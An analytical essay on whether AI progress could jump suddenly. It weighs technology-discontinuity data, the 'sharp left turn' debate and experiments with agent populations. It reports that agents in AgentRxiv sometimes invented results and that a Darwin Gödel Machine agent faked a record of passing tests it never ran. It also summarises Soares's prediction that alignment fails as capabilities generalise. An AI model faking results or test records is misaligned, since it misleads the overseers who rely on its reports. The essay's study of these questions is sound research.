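AI's own record is short, so other technologies offer a useful comparison. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess programs. In 20 of the trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, which are jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 equaled at least a century of progress. Many came from trends too irregular to extend with confidence, so AI Impacts also counted "robust" cases, in which the new value clearly broke the earlier pattern. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than a century.

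| Advance | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |
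| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | None over 10 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in recognising images | None over 10 |

The last two rows are the closest to language models. AlexNet was a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped start the current AI boom. Surprisingly, it does not qualify. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with, and errors had already been falling. To qualify, AlexNet would have had to make ten years of progress at once, which was nearly impossible in such a fast-moving contest.

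The choice of trend can matter as much in this survey as it does for fossil brains. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a particular curve of ever-accelerating growth. Several jumps marked a lasting change of pace. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before printing arrived and every 43 years afterwards. The faster growth in AI since 2024 looks like a similar change of pace without an initial jump.

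About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied (12 of 38) had at least one large and robust discontinuity. That is too high an estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many of them from the public. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined a separate list of 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. If a closer look confirmed a third of those by AI Impacts' standard, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and even that may be too high for AI Impacts' kind of case.

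A forecast for AI based on this depends on whether we count years or new data points. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, which gives a chance of around 1% over a decade. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were discontinuities of this kind. If AI developers set thirty new records on some measure in the same decade, and each had that chance, the probability of at least one discontinuity would be about 34%. Under either method, the probability of a jump near the human level in particular must be lower.

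A defender of the evolutionary argument would object to the comparison with ships and bridges because the argument claims that intelligence differs from other technologies. The survey does not refute that claim, and its largest cases lend it some support. Nuclear weapons and the telegraph each replaced an old physical process with a very different one, and a new kind of AI might do the same. In 2018, AI Impacts said it would think jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI progress had included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure people had already been trying to improve. ARC-AGI-3 is too new to meet that condition, and Astra's three- or four-year gain without written reasoning is smaller than the ten years AI Impacts requires. But for people who have to prepare for the next model, an unexpected three-year gain in AI could matter more than a century's gain in shipbuilding.

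## Learning within a lifetime, culture and AI training

Several of the earlier cases suggest that humans pulled ahead of other apes largely because they began to pass on more knowledge than they lost. AI may have yet to take an equivalent step, may have already taken it, or may have no such step to take. The main writers on this question agree about much of what happened to hominins, but disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to which part of that history.

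### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that AI systems will at some point begin to work very well in areas far beyond their training, a change he calls a "sharp left turn". These areas include physics, bioengineering and psychology, and skill in them would let an AI reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. The AI would probably not need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering.

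He also predicts that the system's alignment, the match between its goals and what its developers intended, will fail at the same time. Selection favoured apes that left more offspring by giving them appetites for food and sex. Once people understood how this worked, they invented contraception, which let them satisfy the appetite for sex without having children. The prediction about alignment needs its own evidence, because a sudden gain in ability would not be enough to establish it.

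The prediction about ability is based on an analogy with evolution, a slow process that built a much faster one. Selection shaped brains over millions of years, and people with those brains then developed farming and industry in a few thousand. Developers similarly train a model by adjusting its parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. Soares thinks something inside the model could start to gain ability far faster than those adjustments add it.

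### What animals lose when they die

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution shapes the genome, and the genome builds a brain that learns throughout life. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit genes that selection has barely changed and start learning again from almost nothing.

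Pope supposes that a brain makes two small changes to itself every second. That comes to about 1.2 billion changes over a 20-year generation, in which evolution takes one step. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture adds about 100,000 changes for each step of evolution. Changes in a brain and changes in a population's genes are different units, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how progress could have become far faster without any sudden improvement in the brain. Brains had already been learning quickly for a very long time, and culture let people pass on some of what they learned.

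To recreate this situation, an AI developer would have to let a model learn for a billion steps, delete it, slightly change the design and start again. Nobody trains AI that way, because it would waste a lot of computing power. Developers test settings on small models and then spend most of their computing power on one large model. Some researchers have built systems that run one learning process inside another. In one, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner process.

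Pope compares evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from this about the safety of their own cars.

A critic might point out that developers also throw learning away, since they often train a new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before, so perfect reuse would not help much. If each model uses five times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used

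1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

as much as the newest. Recovering everything they learned would be worth at most a 25% increase in computing power, which is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

In a later reply to critics, Pope argues that Soares's inference works only if the human jump would have been unlikely without a general tendency for learning systems to make such jumps. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain even without that tendency, because evolution was wasting so much learning. This sets *p* close to 1 in Christiano's calculation, so the human case barely changes the odds. That is too confident unless Pope can also explain why culture took off in hominins and in no other animal.

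### Why other animals' traditions did not take off

Many animals pass on what they learn. Young lions watch their elders hunt, and adult meerkats bring their pups scorpions with the stings removed so that the pups can practise. If culture's great advantage was that knowledge outlived the individuals who learned it, it seems odd that none of these species developed technology.

Pope answers that they already pass on as much knowledge as they can. Suppose each generation discovers 10 new units of knowledge. In one species, the young can learn at most 30 units from their elders, while in another they can learn everything.

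| Generation | Knowledge with a limit of 30 | Knowledge without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 1,000 |

The two species look the same for the first four generations. After that, the limited channel gives each generation a fixed advantage over animals that learn nothing from their elders, while the unlimited channel gives an advantage that keeps growing. This fits both the Zambian chimpanzees' success with the puzzle box and Morgan and Feldman's idea of open-ended culture.

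Pope's argument does not explain what removed the limit, and he says he was not trying to explain that. His argument needs wasted learning to have been one necessary cause of the human jump, and it allows for others, such as a suitable environment or a habit of paying attention to other members of the species. This leaves a gap in the case for ignoring evolution. If some general mental ability removed the limit, an AI might still lack that ability and gain a great deal from acquiring it. But someone who doesn't know what removed the limit has little basis for saying that AI is about to acquire it.

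### Learning without a trainer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) he thinks a different comparison still gives cause for concern. He compares the genome to the code that developers write, and a human lifetime of learning to the training of a model. He then imagines an engineer called Ev who designed the human brain and drives such as hunger and pain 100,000 years ago, then left people alone until 2025.

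Ev would return to find that people's brains had barely changed but their world was unrecognisable. People had produced all the new knowledge themselves, without anyone outside giving them larger brains, better teachers or new textbooks. Language models have also improved quickly, but mainly because developers kept supplying more computing power and data and better training methods. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the point at which AI can produce new knowledge by itself, as people did after Ev left.

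Byrnes divides that ability into three parts: producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those without limit. Pope's account of culture mostly covers the first part, and there language models already resemble humans more than other animals. Byrnes argues that the other two parts matter just as much. Without selection, for example, a system that spreads ideas will also spread nonsense.

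Selection is easy where software can check the answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero could become superhuman at chess by playing against itself because the rules determine the result of every game. In mathematics, a program called Lean can check formal proofs. But no such software exists for law, military strategy or running a business. Human mathematicians developed their subject without Lean by judging which ideas were plausible and fitted together, an ability Byrnes calls discernment.

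Pope argued in 2023 that a system can teach itself a subject if it is better at telling good work from bad than at producing good work. It can then generate many attempts and learn from its best ones. Byrnes accepts this but thinks it is incomplete, because the ability to tell good work from bad can also improve with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers.

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake while working on a problem, but they could not permanently correct their own knowledge as a person does. He warned that this claim might soon be out of date. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, but mathematics is the easiest subject to check. A better test of his view would be an AI that keeps building on its own earlier work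 in a field where results can't be checked automatically.

He does not insist that the change will be sudden. He would bet on it being more gradual than a single training run, and suggests it might take a couple of years.

Another objection is that this kind of learning is only one of many things AI does inefficiently. Researchers will probably build clumsy versions of it first and then improve them, which is Christiano's general argument for smooth progress. Byrnes has answered with a thought experiment in which someone has a week to devise a new experiment. They would do much better by choosing what to read and stopping to think than by reading random papers at one word per second. That is true of people, but today's models might not gain as much from the same freedom. Their developers may still get more from each unit of computing power by having them predict text.

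Computing power also limits how much learning AI systems are currently wasting. If a company uses as much computing power to run a model as to train it, a model that learned from all its use would have twice as much computing power behind its learning, far short of 100,000 times as much. To open a comparable gap, the new method would have to get far more learning out of each unit of computing power, as humans get more than AI does out of each page of a book. Humans are evidence that such efficiency is possible, but not that AI researchers will find it all at once.

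### Copies that share what they learn

An AI system may not need to learn faster than a person if its copies can pool what they learn, an advantage Yudkowsky raised in 2013. Pope assumed that people pass on one ten-thousandth of what they learn. If AI copies could pass on a tenth, that share would be a thousand times as large. In Henrich's model, this would be like a huge improvement in copying accuracy.

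Copying a finished model is easy, but combining what two copies have learned separately is harder. The copies will have changed many of the same parameters in different ways, and averaging those changes can damage both sets of skills. Training a model on something new can also make it forget what it learned earlier. Developers avoid much of this difficulty by pooling experience before the model learns from it. In reinforcement learning, for example, many copies attempt tasks at once and a single model learns from all the attempts. The existing trend therefore already includes some of the benefit of sharing.

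Copies can also leave one another notes. The words arrive intact, but the writer may leave out something important and the reader may misunderstand the rest, so notes have some of the weaknesses of human teaching. Identical copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups may have done best because they explored different designs. A thousand copies of one model may be much less useful than a thousand people with different experiences, even if the copies communicate perfectly.

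A reliable way to merge what separate copies of a model learn in use would be the closest AI equivalent to a rise in transmission fidelity. It could cause a tipping point if copies now forget or duplicate almost everything they discover. The size of the gain would depend on how much they discover that is both new and useful, which can't be inferred from how easily models are copied.

### Has AI already inherited human culture?

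Language models learn from books, scientific papers, computer code and conversations, so in one sense they received human culture at the start. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, print and libraries, which also let people use what others know. If the comparison is right, AI has already taken the step that separated humans from other apes and cannot take it again.

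Hominins gained little from being good at copying while there was little to copy. But a language model has a vast amount of text from the start of training, and its training rewards it for using that text, so there should be no moment when culture suddenly becomes worth learning for the model. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly concede that language may not act as a threshold for AI.

This is a good argument against expecting AI to repeat the origin of language, but access to text doesn't guarantee the ability to use it. A chimpanzee in a library would learn nothing from the books. GPT-2 and the models of 2026 learned from much of the same written culture, and the later models can do far more with it. A model could therefore still gain a lot by getting better at using the culture it has already been trained on.

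The supply of text is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text written by humans, and that developers would use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. If inherited knowledge is the main source of progress, progress should slow as unused text runs out, unless AI systems add knowledge of their own.

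Adding knowledge takes more than producing text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on the output of an earlier one, then trained another on that model's output, and so on. The text got worse with each generation until it was nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not collapse if each generation was also trained on the original human data and the text from all previous generations. Keeping the old text prevented a loss but did not produce new discoveries, which also require a way to pick out the better ideas.

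### Experiments with populations of agents

In 2025, two teams tested whether groups of AI agents can build on one another's work when something does select among the results. AI agents are models that can take a series of actions, such as writing and running programs.

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor gave teams of agents a shared archive like the ones scientists use. The teams looked for better ways to prompt a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 mathematics problems. They put reports of their results in the archive and read earlier reports before trying again. The model solved 70.2% of the problems without help. Agents that could read earlier work raised this to 78.2%, while agents without access to it levelled off at about 74%. Three teams that shared an archive reached 79.8%.

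Three teams beat one by only 1.6 percentage points, or eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Three teams also did more work in total. The benefit of reading earlier reports looks larger, at around 22 problems. But picking the best of many methods by their scores on one set of problems favours methods that got lucky on it. The agents also sometimes invented results, so people had to check their reports.

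In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had coding agents rewrite the software that controlled them, while the underlying language model stayed the same. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, and the agent studied its failures and changed its own code. The system then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it still worked. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a test of fixing real software faults had risen from 20% to 50%. On a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Agents improved less when the system kept only the latest version, which suggests that it helped to keep older designs that did not look best at the time.

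This experiment resembles human culture in that ability more than doubled while the "brain" stayed the same. But it depended on tests with clear scores, and even these did not prevent cheating. One agent faked a record of its code passing tests that it had never run. The starting software was also simple, so the agents may mostly have rediscovered improvements that human programmers already knew.

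Both experiments used models much weaker than the best of 2026, and neither ran long enough to show whether improvement would continue. The experiments do show that agents can accumulate useful methods when their work is scored by a fixed measure. That is more than any ape has done in a laboratory, but it falls short of the open-ended process Byrnes describes, because people chose the goal and supplied the test.

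### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI can also improve AI by helping with the research. In an early example from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to write and improve programs, found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini. This shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. An AI system thus helped to produce its own successor, though this feedback loop was very weak.

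More recent figures are much larger. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure is not independent. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

Those two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only

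1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. AI would have to remove at least half of the time research takes in order to double its speed. Claude may also speed up work that it does not lead, so 1.35 is not a strict limit. But some of the remaining time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry by thinking faster. If a researcher plans for a week and then waits three weeks for a training run, an AI that does the planning in an hour saves only about a quarter of the time.

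Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined the quality of agents' research. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The answers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may be strict when judging work on their own subject. Still, the results fit Byrnes's distinction, because the agents could carry out the work but did not show enough judgement.

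Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. A simple model shows what that means. Suppose that human researchers improve AI by one unit, and that the better AI speeds up research enough to add another *k* units. Those improvements add *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1/(1 − *k*)

| *k* | Total improvement from one unit of human progress |
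|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If *k* is below 1, AI multiplies what people achieve, but progress still stops if they stop. At 1 or above, progress continues without them until something lowers *k*, such as a shortage of chips or of easy discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares's chain reaction follows the same arithmetic, but here researchers can try to measure the quantity that has to exceed 1. In this model there would be some warning, because progress would already be several times faster by the time *k* approached 1. The warning could be short if *k* rose as quickly as Claude's share of the work did between February and August.

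### Which of these would resemble the human case?

Mowshowitz and Pope disagree about how closely AI research by AI systems resembles human culture. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) thinks that AI systems helping to develop AI are very much like people working out how to teach other people, and that AI systems seeking out new data are like people creating lessons for their children. Pope accepts that these two processes could cause a fast takeoff. But he considers the first only slightly similar to what happened in humans and the second moderately similar, and he thinks neither would release a comparable store of wasted learning.

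Pope is more convincing about the first. Human culture changed what people knew while their brains stayed nearly the same, whereas an AI that designs a better AI changes the learner itself. Byrnes says the human equivalent would be early people using selective breeding or biotechnology to have cleverer children, which they never did. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore don't need the comparison with apes, so evidence against it doesn't refute them. Their case depends on the size of *k*. The same goes for forecasts based on more chips or a much better training method.

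An AI that seeks out its own data is closer to the human case, because its knowledge could grow while its design stayed the same. Pope expects the need for new experiments to limit this growth, since scientists can't get far in a new field by thinking alone. Byrnes objects that some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement, and that many discoveries could be made from published data that nobody has analysed properly. Both effects are real, and their balance will differ between subjects, since mathematics needs no new measurements and a drug trial takes months however clever its designer is.

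Self-directed learning and the pooling of skills between copies are probably the closest AI equivalents of cumulative culture. The human case provides some evidence here, since learners with a fixed design went from stone tools to spacecraft without an outside teacher. But this took people about 100,000 years, and most of the growth came in the last 12,000. A forecaster who predicts that AI would do the same in months has to base that on how fast computers run, how well copies share what they learn and how long experiments take.
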